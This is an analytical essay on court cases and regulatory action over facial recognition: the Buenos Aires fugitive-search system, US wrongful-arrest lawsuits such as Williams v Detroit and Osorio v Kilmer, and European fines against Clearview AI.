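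This design could produce wrongful stops even if the software never made a mistake. If someone entered the wrong identity number on a warrant, the registry would return an innocent person's photograph, and the cameras would correctly recognise that person in the street. An error of this kind led police to detain Guillermo Ibarrola for six days in 2019 over a robbery, although they wanted another man with the same name.

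Liberatori cites five more people whose cases the city's ombudsman had recorded, one of whom police had stopped twice. Officers stopped another man on a metro platform because a warrant for a 2002 armed robbery mistakenly carried his identity number. They took him to a police station, fingerprinted and photographed him, and released him after more than three hours. The warrant was still in the database ten weeks later. In another case, eight officers ran after a woman at Retiro station and held her for an hour over a warrant that a court had reportedly withdrawn.

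The later appeal judgment, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), records figures that the human rights organisation CELS took from a city document: police had brought 1,648 people before the courts and wrongly stopped 141. If those were all the stops, about one in 13 was a mistake. The city replied that there had been no false alerts since it adjusted the system in September 2019, and that any later wrongful stops came from errors in the national database. Liberatori rejected this defence, treating errors in the database as part of the system because the city had chosen to run its cameras on it.

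### Checking the minister's account

In 2020 the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a law and technology group, sued the city through an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. CELS and two residents later joined the case. The city objected that none of them had suffered particular harm. The courts answered that the case concerned collective rights, which any resident could defend, so nobody had to show that a camera had scanned them.

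Roberto Gallardo, the first judge in the case, visited the monitoring centre on 3 November 2021 and had the visit filmed. Marcelo D'Alessandro, the city's security minister, told him that the system had been off since April 2020 because of the pandemic. Masks had made it less reliable. He said it looked only for people the courts wanted, and that loading their data was automatic and involved no discretion. Another official said that staff could not themselves enter a person's identity number to obtain an image of that person's face.

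Gallardo then asked two national ministries for their records. The wanted list had grown from about 35,000 people when the system started to about 40,000 later. But between April 2019 and March 2022, the city's security ministry had queried the identity registry some 9.9 million times for data on more than seven million different people. On 11 April 2022 Gallardo suspended the system and ordered the airport security police to seize its data for examination. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reported that the people whose data the city had accessed included politicians, trade unionists, judges and journalists.

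The 9.9 million figure shows that the ministry looked up millions of people, but not that cameras searched for that many. The registry had a single connection for the whole ministry and did not record the purpose of each query, so some or even most of the queries may have been ordinary identity checks. City officials said the facial recognition system could hold at most 100,000 people. Liberatori later wrote that the queries had been used to feed the system, which seems to go further than the evidence.

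The system's files are better evidence of whom the cameras were used to find. Pablo Kaplan of the airport security police examined the files, and two officers from the city's police observed his work and agreed with his main conclusion.

| What the examiners found | Number |
|---|---|
| People loaded into the search system | 40,689 |
| Identity numbers in the search system that were not on the wanted lists | 8,045 |
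| Identity numbers in the file that updated the system that were not on the wanted lists | 7,414 |
| Records of people that someone had permanently deleted by hand | 356 |

Liberatori added the second and third figures and concluded that the city had searched for 15,459 people without any legal basis. But one file supplied the other, so many people probably appear in both. The safer figure is 8,045, about one in five of the people in the system. Some of these may be clerical errors, since the national database contained so many errors that its managers cut it from 46,000 records to 33,000 in 2020. Error is a harder explanation to accept for the 84 people whom someone had loaded under the label "Interpol". None of them was on the wanted list, and some of their photographs carried the watermark of Peru's identity registry.

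The examiners inferred the 356 deletions from gaps in the numbering of the records. Databases can also skip a number when they fail to save an entry, so the true count may be lower. If records were deleted, nobody can now establish whose they were or why the city was looking for those people. The examiners also could not determine who had added or removed records. Seventeen accounts had full administrator rights, and Liberatori found that none could be traced to a real person. Some accounts had names such as "Admin" and "Testing".

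The files also showed constant use of the system until 22 March 2020 and occasional use until 12 December, eight months after the minister said it had been switched off.

### Unconstitutional, but not banned

In July 2022, before Gallardo could decide the case, the city's top court removed him from it after a challenge by the city, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. Liberatori took over and ruled on 7 September.

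Liberatori ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally because it had not put the necessary safeguards in place. A 2020 city law required a commission of legislators to monitor the cameras, but more than a year later the legislature had not set up the commission. The ombudsman had not received the information it needed to do its job. The ministry had not done an internal audit and could not show that it had assessed the risks to people's data before the launch. She also annulled everything the ministry had done with the system without a verifiable court order.

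Gallardo had also asked the criminal courts whether the system had been useful to them. Most of those that answered had not used it or had no relevant records, and only three called it useful or effective. These answers are weak support for a network that scanned an entire city, though they do not prove that it was ineffective, because a court might not know how police had found a fugitive.

Both sides appealed. On 28 April 2023 the appeal judges, Carlos Balbín and Fabiana Schafrik, upheld the ruling and added to Liberatori's conditions. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed* (2023) presents the result as confirmation that the city had run the system outside the law and without oversight. Before restarting it, the city must meet three conditions:

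- The legislators' commission and the ombudsman must be able to oversee the system properly.
- The oversight bodies must test whether the software affects some groups of people differently.
- The city must explain the system and its rules through neighbourhood security forums, and pass residents' comments to the ministry.

ODIA and the two residents wanted the judges to strike the system down completely. The judges said this would be premature, because the city had never run the system with all the safeguards the law required. This is a cautious way to treat an elected government's policy, but it let the city's failures postpone a decision on whether scanning everyone to find fugitives is proportionate at all.

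The residents had also asked what Argentina's last military dictatorship would have done with such a system. The judges called the argument hypothetical and said that a dictatorship could misuse any public policy. That is a fair point, but the examiners had found unexplained searches under an elected government.

The condition on bias resembles the *Bridges* ruling, and Buenos Aires had a similar problem with its supplier. The city had bought a licence for the software and said it had no access to the source code, which the developer would not reveal. Costa, in *Sistema de reconocimiento facial de prófugos*, argues that the appeal judges overlooked the purchase of the software.

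*Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that the system was still suspended at the end of December 2025, although several Argentine provinces were introducing similar ones. It is unclear whether the city has since met the conditions. The ruling covers only this system. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) describes how the city has kept adding cameras, while the national security ministry has adopted a protocol for retrospective facial recognition and bought a licence for Clearview AI.

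### What access to the logs changed

The judges in Strasbourg had only what the two sides and outside groups sent them. They could draw conclusions from Russia's silence, but they could not send anyone to inspect a server in Moscow. Gallardo was able to have the Buenos Aires system inspected, which let him look beyond the people who already knew they had been affected. Glukhin could sue because police had arrested him, but most of the 8,045 people whom the Buenos Aires system was looking for without an apparent legal basis would never have found out, because people notice nothing unusual when the cameras fail to match them.

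The logs also let the judges check the minister's assurances against evidence, rather than only weigh them against the claimants' suspicions. Liberatori could therefore reject the minister's claims that the system searched only for wanted people, that its data came in automatically and that it had been off since April 2020.

Liberatori based her finding that the system was unconstitutional mainly on the missing safeguards and the errors in the national database, which she could establish from official letters and the ombudsman's report. She treated the mismatch between the wanted lists and the city's data separately, as support for her order annulling any searches made without a court order.

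The Argentine courts were also better placed than Strasbourg to enforce their rulings, but their task was fairly easy. Gallardo suspended a system the city had already stopped using, so his order only prevented a restart. A judge might find it harder to switch off cameras that were leading to arrests every day.

The most useful records in Buenos Aires concerned who was on the watchlist, which accounts could change it and when the cameras were running. A police force can keep all of these records and still delete the faces of passers-by immediately.

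Liberatori wrote that such a system should not allow permanent manual deletion. But neither she nor the appeal judges made this a condition of restarting the system or ordered the city to give each user a named account. Unless the oversight bodies insist on these changes, the city could meet the formal conditions and still be unable to show who had put a person on the list.

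## Wrongful arrests in the United States

In the United States, a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest usually concerns only the arrest itself, unlike in Buenos Aires, where wrongful stops were part of the evidence against a whole camera system. The person arrested sues the officer, and sometimes the city, for money, and the judge considers whether police had enough evidence to arrest that person.

Nearly all of these suits concern retrospective facial recognition. Police ran a still from a video of the crime through the software and arrested someone it matched to the image. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, knows of at least 15 such wrongful arrests, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested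 in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota.

Live facial recognition has hardly reached the American courts. Few police forces openly use it, and a passer-by has much less law to rely on than Edward Bridges had in Cardiff. American courts have generally held that people have no constitutional privacy in what they show to everyone in the street, including their faces. A federal court will also hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury, which is hard to show when a computer has scanned a face and discarded the result. (An Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their facial data without consent, but it exempts public bodies.)

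New Orleans is the best-known example of live use. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras with live facial recognition and, from early 2023, sent alerts straight to police officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use the technology only to search for specific suspects in violent crimes. The police chief stopped the automatic alerts in April 2025, and the Washington Post revealed them the next month.

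Even a person arrested because of one of these alerts might have had no federal claim. If a court had already issued a warrant for him, police could lawfully arrest him however they found him, and breaking a city ordinance does not in itself violate the US Constitution. Everyone else who walked past the cameras would have had to find out about the alerts before they could sue.

### How a wrongful arrest becomes a lawsuit

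The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, quoted in Luckett (2025), protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows a warrant only "upon probable cause". An arrest is a seizure, so police need probable cause to make one, which means a fair probability, given the facts they know, that the person committed the offence. A jury needs much stronger proof to convict.

To get an arrest warrant, an officer describes the evidence in a sworn statement, and a magistrate decides whether it establishes probable cause. The magistrate rarely sees anything beyond that statement. If she signs the warrant, the officer is usually safe from a lawsuit because a judge approved the arrest. The main exception is an officer who deliberately or recklessly included something false or left out something important. The court then removes the false parts, adds the missing facts, and decides whether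 the corrected statement would still have established probable cause.

Robert Dillon's pending suit in Florida depends on this test. Police were investigating an attempted child abduction at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and the software matched the suspect to Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, some 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the officer of leaving out that the image was of low quality, that Dillon strongly denied the crime, and that his distinctive features differed from the suspect's. It also accuses the officer of omitting a search of licence plate readers, which had indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Dillon's lawyers asked on 30 November 2026 to add the allegation that police had contradictory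 facial recognition results and never showed them to the judge.

The 93% in that headline is normally a similarity score, not the chance that police have the right man. In a database of millions of faces, several strangers might score as high. A magistrate who saw only the number could reasonably think the case against Dillon was strong.

People like Dillon sue under an 1871 civil rights law that covers officials who violate constitutional rights. Officers usually claim **qualified immunity**, which protects an official unless he violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Often this means that earlier judgments on similar facts must have made it obvious that he was breaking the law. People suing over a new technology may have no such judgments to cite. Cushing, in *qualified immunity*, quotes the federal appeal judge Don Willett, who complained that officials can escape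 consequences "as long as they were the first to behave badly".

A city does not have this immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy, established practice or failure to train its officers caused the violation.

### Williams v City of Detroit

In 2018 a man stole from a Shinola watch shop in Detroit. Police had a still from the shop's video searched against a database using facial recognition software, which returned Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a possible match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the still as grainy and badly lit, with the thief looking away from the camera. Williams is Black, and the ACLU argued that the software is especially unreliable for Black people in such conditions.

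The complaint also quotes James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, as saying that the technology on its own would misidentify people about 96% of the time. A high rate is partly to be expected, because the software returns a list of candidates and at most one of them can be the culprit, but it is still a good reason not to arrest someone just for being on the list.

The police sought confirmation by showing six photographs, including Williams's, to a Shinola employee, who picked him. However, the employee had not been in the shop during the theft and had only seen the video, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The employee was therefore comparing a poor image with photographs, as the software had, and could easily make the same mistake. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so he was likely to stand out among the six.

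Officers arrested Williams on 9 January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He sued the detective and the city in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he argued that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, and that Detroit had no facial recognition policy when it ran the search.

Detroit settled the case before trial in June 2024. Without admitting liability, it agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024) and to adopt new rules. The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and several directly address what happened to Williams.

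| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rules under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched a poor image | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and disclose anything that makes a result less reliable |
| The crime was a theft from a shop | Police can search only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and the most serious home invasions |
| The match led straight to a line-up | Police need independent, reliable evidence against someone before holding a line-up |
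| The person who picked him had not seen the theft | Only eyewitnesses take part; they see one photograph at a time, from an officer who does not know which is the suspect |
| The match and the line-up led to his arrest | Police need further independent evidence for an arrest or a warrant |
| The magistrate did not get the full picture | Police must attach the facial recognition report to any request for a warrant |

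Police also cannot tell the witness that they used facial recognition, or put the photograph the search returned into the line-up. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead, and they must record how many other photographs of the same person were in the database. This is useful because if the software matched one photograph of a man but ranked four others of him far down the list, the match is probably weak.

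The rules ban live facial recognition, searches by phone and use of the software on recorded video, although police can search with a still from a video. An officer who breaks the rules can be fired.

Detroit also had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead came before an arrest or a warrant. If the only evidence was the match, or the match and a line-up, the police had to tell the prosecutor. According to the ACLU's summary of the settlement (2024), prosecutors may then pass this on to defence lawyers. The audit could therefore help people who never knew that police had searched for their faces.

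The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and Detroit cannot weaken the new protections before then. But only Williams and the city are parties to it, so anyone else whom Detroit police wrongly arrest could cite the rules as evidence but would probably have to bring a new lawsuit.

### Have Detroit's rules worked?

Under an earlier, simpler rule that Detroit adopted in 2019, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. In February 2023 its officers nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another mistaken match. Police could comply with the 2019 rule by adding a line-up, but the ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in her case that an identification based solely on a facial recognition result is "inherently suggestive". The 2024 rules address this by requiring other evidence before and after the line-up.

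BridgeDetroit reports that Detroit police made 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the decline to rules it introduced in August 2024.

The rules cannot explain the whole fall. At the 2023 rate of about eight searches a month, the department would have passed 28 searches by mid-April 2024. Officers must have cut back before the rules came in, perhaps because of the lawsuits and bad publicity.

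A smaller share of searches also now produces a lead. In 2020, 60% of 115 requests resulted in a possible match, compared with one of the nine in 2025. If the 2020 rate still applied, nine requests would produce one match or none only about once in 260 times. The examiners are probably stricter now, or are searching a smaller set of photographs. Either change would reduce the risk to innocent people but might also miss some offenders.

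This is good evidence that the rules changed what police do, but much weaker evidence about wrongful arrests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It had finished the audit but could not immediately summarise the findings. All nine people in the 2025 requests were Black men, and all but four of the people in the 2020 requests were Black, so any mistakes the searches cause affect Black people almost exclusively.

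Ramis Wadood, one of Williams's lawyers at the ACLU, welcomed the fall in searches but said the right number was zero. Detroit police still consider the software useful for investigating serious crimes, but it produced one lead in a year, so its benefit to them now seems small.

### Osorio v Kilmer: a match is not probable cause

The Williams case settled without a ruling on whether a match alone can justify an arrest, but a federal judge in Kentucky answered that question in November 2026.

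Police in Florence, Kentucky, were looking for a man who had tried to cash a forged cheque, and facial recognition led Detective Ryan Kilmer to Alain Vizcay Osorio, in Nebraska. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates Osorio's arrest to 2024, though news reports give different dates. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

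Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith refused, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, and that Kilmer did not have qualified immunity at this stage. He also saw "good reason" to believe that a magistrate would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

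If Osorio had needed an earlier judgment about facial recognition, the same rule would have made the first officer to misuse any new AI tool immune. A more sensible test is whether any reasonable officer would know that he needed evidence he could defend, whatever software he was using. That should have been easy to answer in this case. According to the complaint, Florence's policy treated a match only as a lead, and a template for Kentucky police forces by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. Breaching police policy does not automatically breach the Constitution, but it makes it harder for an officer to claim that nobody could have known a match was not enough.

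On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied only on the software. Kilmer could still win if the evidence shows that he did more. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other judges. An officer who loses on immunity can usually appeal before trial, and an appeal court ruling for Osorio would bind federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

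The word "uncorroborated" leaves open the most difficult question, which is whether evidence counts as corroboration when police found it by starting from the match. The Detroit police could have said that the Shinola employee corroborated the match to Williams, so Meredith's rule might not have helped him. Officers who know about the ruling could learn to add a quick line-up, and a court would then have to decide whether that counts. Detroit's rules address this problem in detail.

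Meredith's ruling is also about arrests. Police need less evidence to stop someone briefly than to arrest him, so the ruling does not settle what an American officer may do when a live system sends an alert.

### A casino's match and the right to see how a search was done

Jason Killinger's suit in Reno, Nevada, is the arrest case that comes closest to live facial recognition. In 2023 the Peppermill casino's system matched him to a man it had banned, and a police officer arrested him even though he was carrying identification in his own name. His fingerprints later showed that he was not the banned man. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up his case in September 2026.

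In Killinger's case, unlike Osorio's, the officer did not run the search. He relied on a private business, whose software he could not check, and he was holding evidence that the match was wrong. Police can normally act on what a witness or a security guard tells them. But a guard who only repeats a software match has not seen a crime, so an officer should probably give his report no more weight than the match itself.

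The 1871 law mainly covers public officials, so it is of little use against the casino. Consumer protection law can apply to a business's own use of the software, as it did in the federal order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

New York police ran a facial recognition search for New Jersey detectives investigating an armed robbery, and it returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from photographs. Before his trial, Arteaga asked for details of the search, including the software's error rates and any changes the analyst had made to the image, but the trial judge refused. In *State v Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ruled that he was entitled to the information because he could use it to challenge the police investigation and the witnesses' identifications.

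*Arteaga* goes further than *Bridges*, in which the judges did not order the supplier to disclose anything. A defendant facing prison has a much stronger claim to see the evidence than a passer-by. *Arteaga* also gives the defence a chance to expose a bad match before a conviction, whereas a damages suit comes after the harm.

### Who gets to sue

Damages suits are good at establishing what happened to one person, because lawyers can demand the search results, the image and the warrant application, and can question the officer under oath. An American judge has to consider how the officers behaved, since that is what the claim is about, whereas the judges in *Thompson and Carlo* declined to do so.

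The threat of personal liability should also make officers more careful, but probably less than it seems, because American cities usually pay when their officers lose. Detroit agreed to pay Williams the $300,000. The lawsuit itself may deter officers more, since an officer without immunity can spend years defending a decision to rely on the software.

Some deterrent is necessary. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post finding that officers routinely ignored their own rules and arrested the most likely match without investigating first. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to ban police use of face recognition, but the arrests of Williams and Woodruff are consistent with the finding.

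The main weakness is that people cannot sue over a facial recognition search they do not know about. In Cleveland, police investigating a killing applied for a warrant to search a man's home without telling the judge that they had relied on facial recognition. Police found evidence there and prosecutors charged the man, Tolbert, with murder, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns*. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the prosecutors appealed. The facial recognition search came to light in a murder case with a defence lawyer looking for mistakes, but someone who pleads guilty to a minor theft may never learn how police found him.

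The ACLU's count of 15 wrongful arrests is therefore a minimum, and nobody can turn it into an error rate without knowing how many searches police made and how many arrests followed. New Jersey now requires police to tell defendants about a facial recognition search, according to BridgeDetroit, and a committee of its legislature has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. The notice requirement is probably more useful, because a defendant who doesn't know about a search cannot ask for the information that *Arteaga* entitles him to.

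Settlements also prevent rulings. Because Detroit paid Williams to settle, as the Met paid Shaun Thompson, no court decided whether a match and a bad line-up amounted to probable cause. Williams had good reason to accept, but officers in other states could not learn from his case where the legal limit was. The rules he obtained apply only in Detroit, though they are far more detailed than a judge would normally write and include some that would have been hard to win at trial, such as the audit of other people's cases.

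Bias in the software is harder to challenge in court. The Fourth Amendment imposes no duty like Britain's to check software for bias, and an equal protection claim generally requires proof that officials meant to discriminate. An American city can therefore pay for each wrongful arrest as it comes to light without ever having to test the software that caused it.

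## Clearview AI and Europe's data protection authorities

People who sue over a wrongful arrest sue the officer who relied on a match, but usually not the company that supplied it. Data protection law can apply to suppliers too. European authorities have used it most heavily against Clearview AI, a New York company that sells police a search engine for faces. They imposed penalties of about €105 million on Clearview between 2022 and 2024, but it does not seem to have paid any of them.

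### What Clearview sells

*Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023) gives the fullest public account of the business. The ruling came from the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO in Britain. Clearview's general counsel, Thomas Mulcaire, gave evidence and was cross-examined.

Clearview's automated programs, known as crawlers, visit public websites and copy the pictures they find. The system discards pictures without a face and turns every remaining face into a template, much as a live system does with a passer-by. It keeps the picture, the address of the page it came from and any caption. If the picture came from social media, the system also keeps the profile's link, name and description.

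A customer who wants to identify someone uploads a photograph. The system returns up to 120 similar pictures in order of likeness, each with a green or amber circle showing how close the match is. The customer can open the web page each picture came from. The results come without a percentage or confirmation that two pictures show the same person. If no picture is similar enough, the system returns nothing.

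Clearview scored above 99% for accuracy in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An officer cannot tell from that figure how often a search will bring up a stranger, which becomes more likely as the database grows.

Unlike a custody database, which contains people the police have arrested, Clearview's database can contain anyone whose face is on the public web, even people in the background of someone else's photograph. The crawlers do not access password-protected pages. Clearview's own general crawler follows a website's instruction to keep search engines out, but the outside crawlers that Clearview uses do not.

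In October 2022 Clearview's database held over 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) puts the total at "tens of billions", and Clearview has since advertised more than 60 billion. Growth has probably been slower than the 2022 estimate, because that rate would have taken the total past 100 billion by the end of 2025.

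Clearview's customers are police forces, national security agencies and their contractors. In 2022 they were in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, among other countries. Clearview also served private businesses until 2020. A few British organisations made 721 searches during a free-standing trial between June 2019 and March 2020.

### Five countries, one database

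Privacy groups filed a series of complaints against Clearview in May 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper. *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, published by Privacy International, says that Privacy International and other groups complained in five jurisdictions and that every regulator found Clearview's conduct illegal. The regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the UK fined the company, but Austria's did not. The Dutch authority later carried out its own investigation and imposed the largest fine.

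A company with a European head office normally deals with one lead authority, which acts for the whole EU. Clearview has no office there, so each national authority could act alone and fine it over the same database.

| Country | Date | Penalty | Main breaches | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis; lack of transparency; use of data for a new purpose; no limit on storage | Stop collecting, delete data on people in Italy, appoint an EU representative |
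| UK | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 (€9 million) | No lawful basis; misuse of biometric data; failure to inform people and respect their rights; no impact assessment | Stop collecting, delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Unlawful and secret processing; failure to answer a request for access | Answer the request, stop collecting, delete data on people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | No legal basis; failure to respect access and deletion rights; failure to cooperate | Stop collecting and delete within two months, or pay €100,000 a day |
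| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Failure to show compliance with the 2022 order | Pay the accumulated daily penalty |
| Netherlands | September 2024 (announced) | €30.5 million | Unlawful biometric database; failure to inform people or answer access requests | End the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

The authorities broadly agreed that Clearview's central breach was processing personal data without a legal basis. It had not asked anyone for consent. It could argue that it had a legitimate commercial interest, but the law requires weighing that interest against people's rights and expectations. Someone who posts a holiday photograph does not expect a company to use it to help foreign police identify her.

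The rules on biometric data are stricter. One exception covers sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but a person who posts a photograph of her face has not published a template that a machine can search. In many cases, someone else posted the photograph.

SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI* reports that the ICO also found that Clearview required people who asked whether they were in its database to supply more personal information, including photographs. Clearview has a practical reason to ask for a photograph, since it finds people by face, but people who object to it having their picture may well be reluctant to send another.

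### Has Clearview paid or deleted anything?

There is no sign that any of the authorities has received money from Clearview. Privacy International says the company has "rejected, ignored or evaded" its fines. The situation differs slightly between countries.

- **Italy and Greece.** Neither authority is known to have collected its €20 million or confirmed that Clearview deleted its data.
- **France.** Clearview refused to pay the original fine, according to Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023). The later penalty of €5.2 million is equal to 52 days at the daily rate, and there is no evidence that Clearview paid this either.
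- **The Netherlands.** Clearview did not lodge an objection in time, so it lost the right to appeal. It called the decision unenforceable.
- **The UK.** Clearview does not yet have to pay the fine or carry out the deletion order, because British law suspends both during an appeal.

A regulator can tell whether Clearview has paid a fine, but to confirm that the company had deleted billions of pictures, it would have to inspect Clearview's servers in Virginia. Clearview may have removed individuals who asked. It used to let UK residents opt out of its search results, but they had to make the request themselves, and most did not know the database existed.

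Clearview would also have trouble carrying out a national deletion order even if it wanted to, because its database does not record where people live. The First-tier Tribunal noted Clearview's estimate that only 2% of its pictures carried data showing where they were taken, because websites usually strip this out. A filter that relied on this data would miss nearly all the pictures taken in France, as well as pictures of French residents taken abroad.

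After an American settlement in 2022, Clearview blocked pictures linked to Illinois, using location data, website addresses and words such as "Chicago". A Canadian judge saw no reason why it could not do the same for British Columbia, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. Clearview could use such filters to comply partly with a European order, but they might miss some of the people the order covers. To find everyone, Clearview might have to scrape far less of the web.

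### Why a European fine stops at the border

When a company in France does not pay a French fine, the state can take the money from its bank account. Clearview has no European office, and the First-tier Tribunal found that it had no customers in the EU or UK when the case was heard. A European authority therefore has little to seize and no local income to cut off.

The authority could ask an American court to enforce its fine, but would probably fail. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, but they generally will not enforce another government's fines, which the standard state law on foreign money judgments expressly excludes. The GDPR requires authorities to cooperate with other countries, but it cannot oblige an American court to collect their fines.

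A foreign company that falls under the GDPR but has no office in the EU usually has to appoint a representative there, whom regulators and the public can contact. Italy ordered Clearview to appoint one. But a company that is already ignoring the GDPR can ignore this requirement too, and the representative is not normally liable for the company's fines.

Higher penalties do not help with any of this. France added €5.2 million to a €20 million fine it could not collect. A fine deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to pay it. If Clearview expected a 2% chance of paying the Dutch fine, its expected cost would be about €600,000.

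The fines may still have had some effect. They make it risky for Clearview to open an office or take on customers in Europe, and an investor might worry about the debt. But they could not have caused its departure from the UK, because the British trial ended two years before the ICO's fine.

Authorities have more power over Clearview's users in Europe. Newsio reports that Sweden fined its police authority more than $300,000 in 2021 for using Clearview illegally. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect heavy fines for using it. Penalising users is probably the most effective measure available, because a police force can be found and fined, and has to obey its own country's courts. This protects Europeans from searches by their own police, but police in Mexico or Texas can still find a European's picture.

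### Going after the people in charge

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. He argued that directors are already liable if they know their company is breaking the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to.

Personal liability would matter more to a director than a fine on a company that may never pay, because the director might want to visit Europe, own property there or work for a European company later. But the authority would have to show what each director knew and could have done, and a fine on an American director who stays at home would be as hard to collect as one on the company. It is unclear whether the Dutch investigation has led to any action against an individual.

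In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets each country decide whether to make violations a crime, and Austria punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data with up to a year in prison.

Prosecutors, unlike data protection authorities, can seek an arrest warrant that is valid across the EU, so a manager wanted by Austria would risk arrest when changing planes in Frankfurt. The United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime there, and copying public photographs usually is not, so the main threat is to managers' travel.

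A complaint is also only a request to investigate. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, and it is unclear what they have decided in this case. They would have to prove a person's guilt to a much higher standard than a regulator must meet to fine a company. Austria's data protection authority had already found that Clearview broke the law, which helps noyb, but that finding is weak evidence of what any particular manager intended.

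The EU has since passed a more specific rule. Its AI Act prohibits building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which closely describes Clearview's method. Privacy International warns that the Act's national security exemptions could weaken bans of this kind. The Act also doesn't solve the problem of collecting fines from Clearview, which has no European bank account, and it may not apply at all to a database that an American company builds at home for customers outside Europe.

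People in the database could instead sue for compensation. An American court would be more willing to enforce an award to a private person than a government fine, but it would first ask whether the European court had jurisdiction over Clearview. Each person's loss is small and hard to prove, so a lawyer would need a very large group of claimants to make the case worthwhile.

### The British fine and the question of jurisdiction

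Clearview responded differently in the UK, where it challenged its fine in court. The ICO had investigated the company jointly with the Australian regulator and first proposed a fine of £17 million, according to Decision Marketing's *Red faces at ICO as Clearview AI overturns £7.5m fine*. Six months later, in May 2022, the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it already held.

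Clearview appealed on 29 June 2022. It denied breaking the law but also argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it, and the tribunal considered jurisdiction first. More than four years later, the parties are still arguing about jurisdiction, and no British court has decided whether Clearview's database is lawful.

One of the two conditions the ICO must satisfy is material scope, which concerns the kind of activity. The GDPR does not cover the use of data for activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK version keeps an equivalent exclusion. Clearview says the exclusion applies to it because its customers are foreign police and security agencies.

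The GDPR's **territorial scope** includes companies with no European office if their processing is "related to" monitoring behaviour that takes place in Europe. The UK version applies in the same way to behaviour in the UK. The ICO can meet this test by showing either that Clearview itself monitors people or that its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

The two tribunals answered as follows.

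| | First-tier Tribunal, 2023 | Upper Tribunal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does Clearview itself monitor behaviour? | No | Yes |
| Is its processing related to monitoring by its customers? | Yes | Yes |
| Does serving foreign police put it outside the law? | Yes | No |
| Did the ICO have jurisdiction? | No | Yes |

### The 2023 ruling: related to monitoring, but exempt

The First-tier Tribunal gave its decision in October 2023, almost a year after the hearing. It suggested that a description of behaviour needs a verb. Behaviour therefore includes where a person is, what she is doing and whom she is with, but not her height or hair colour. The tribunal also said that merely putting a name to a face is not monitoring.

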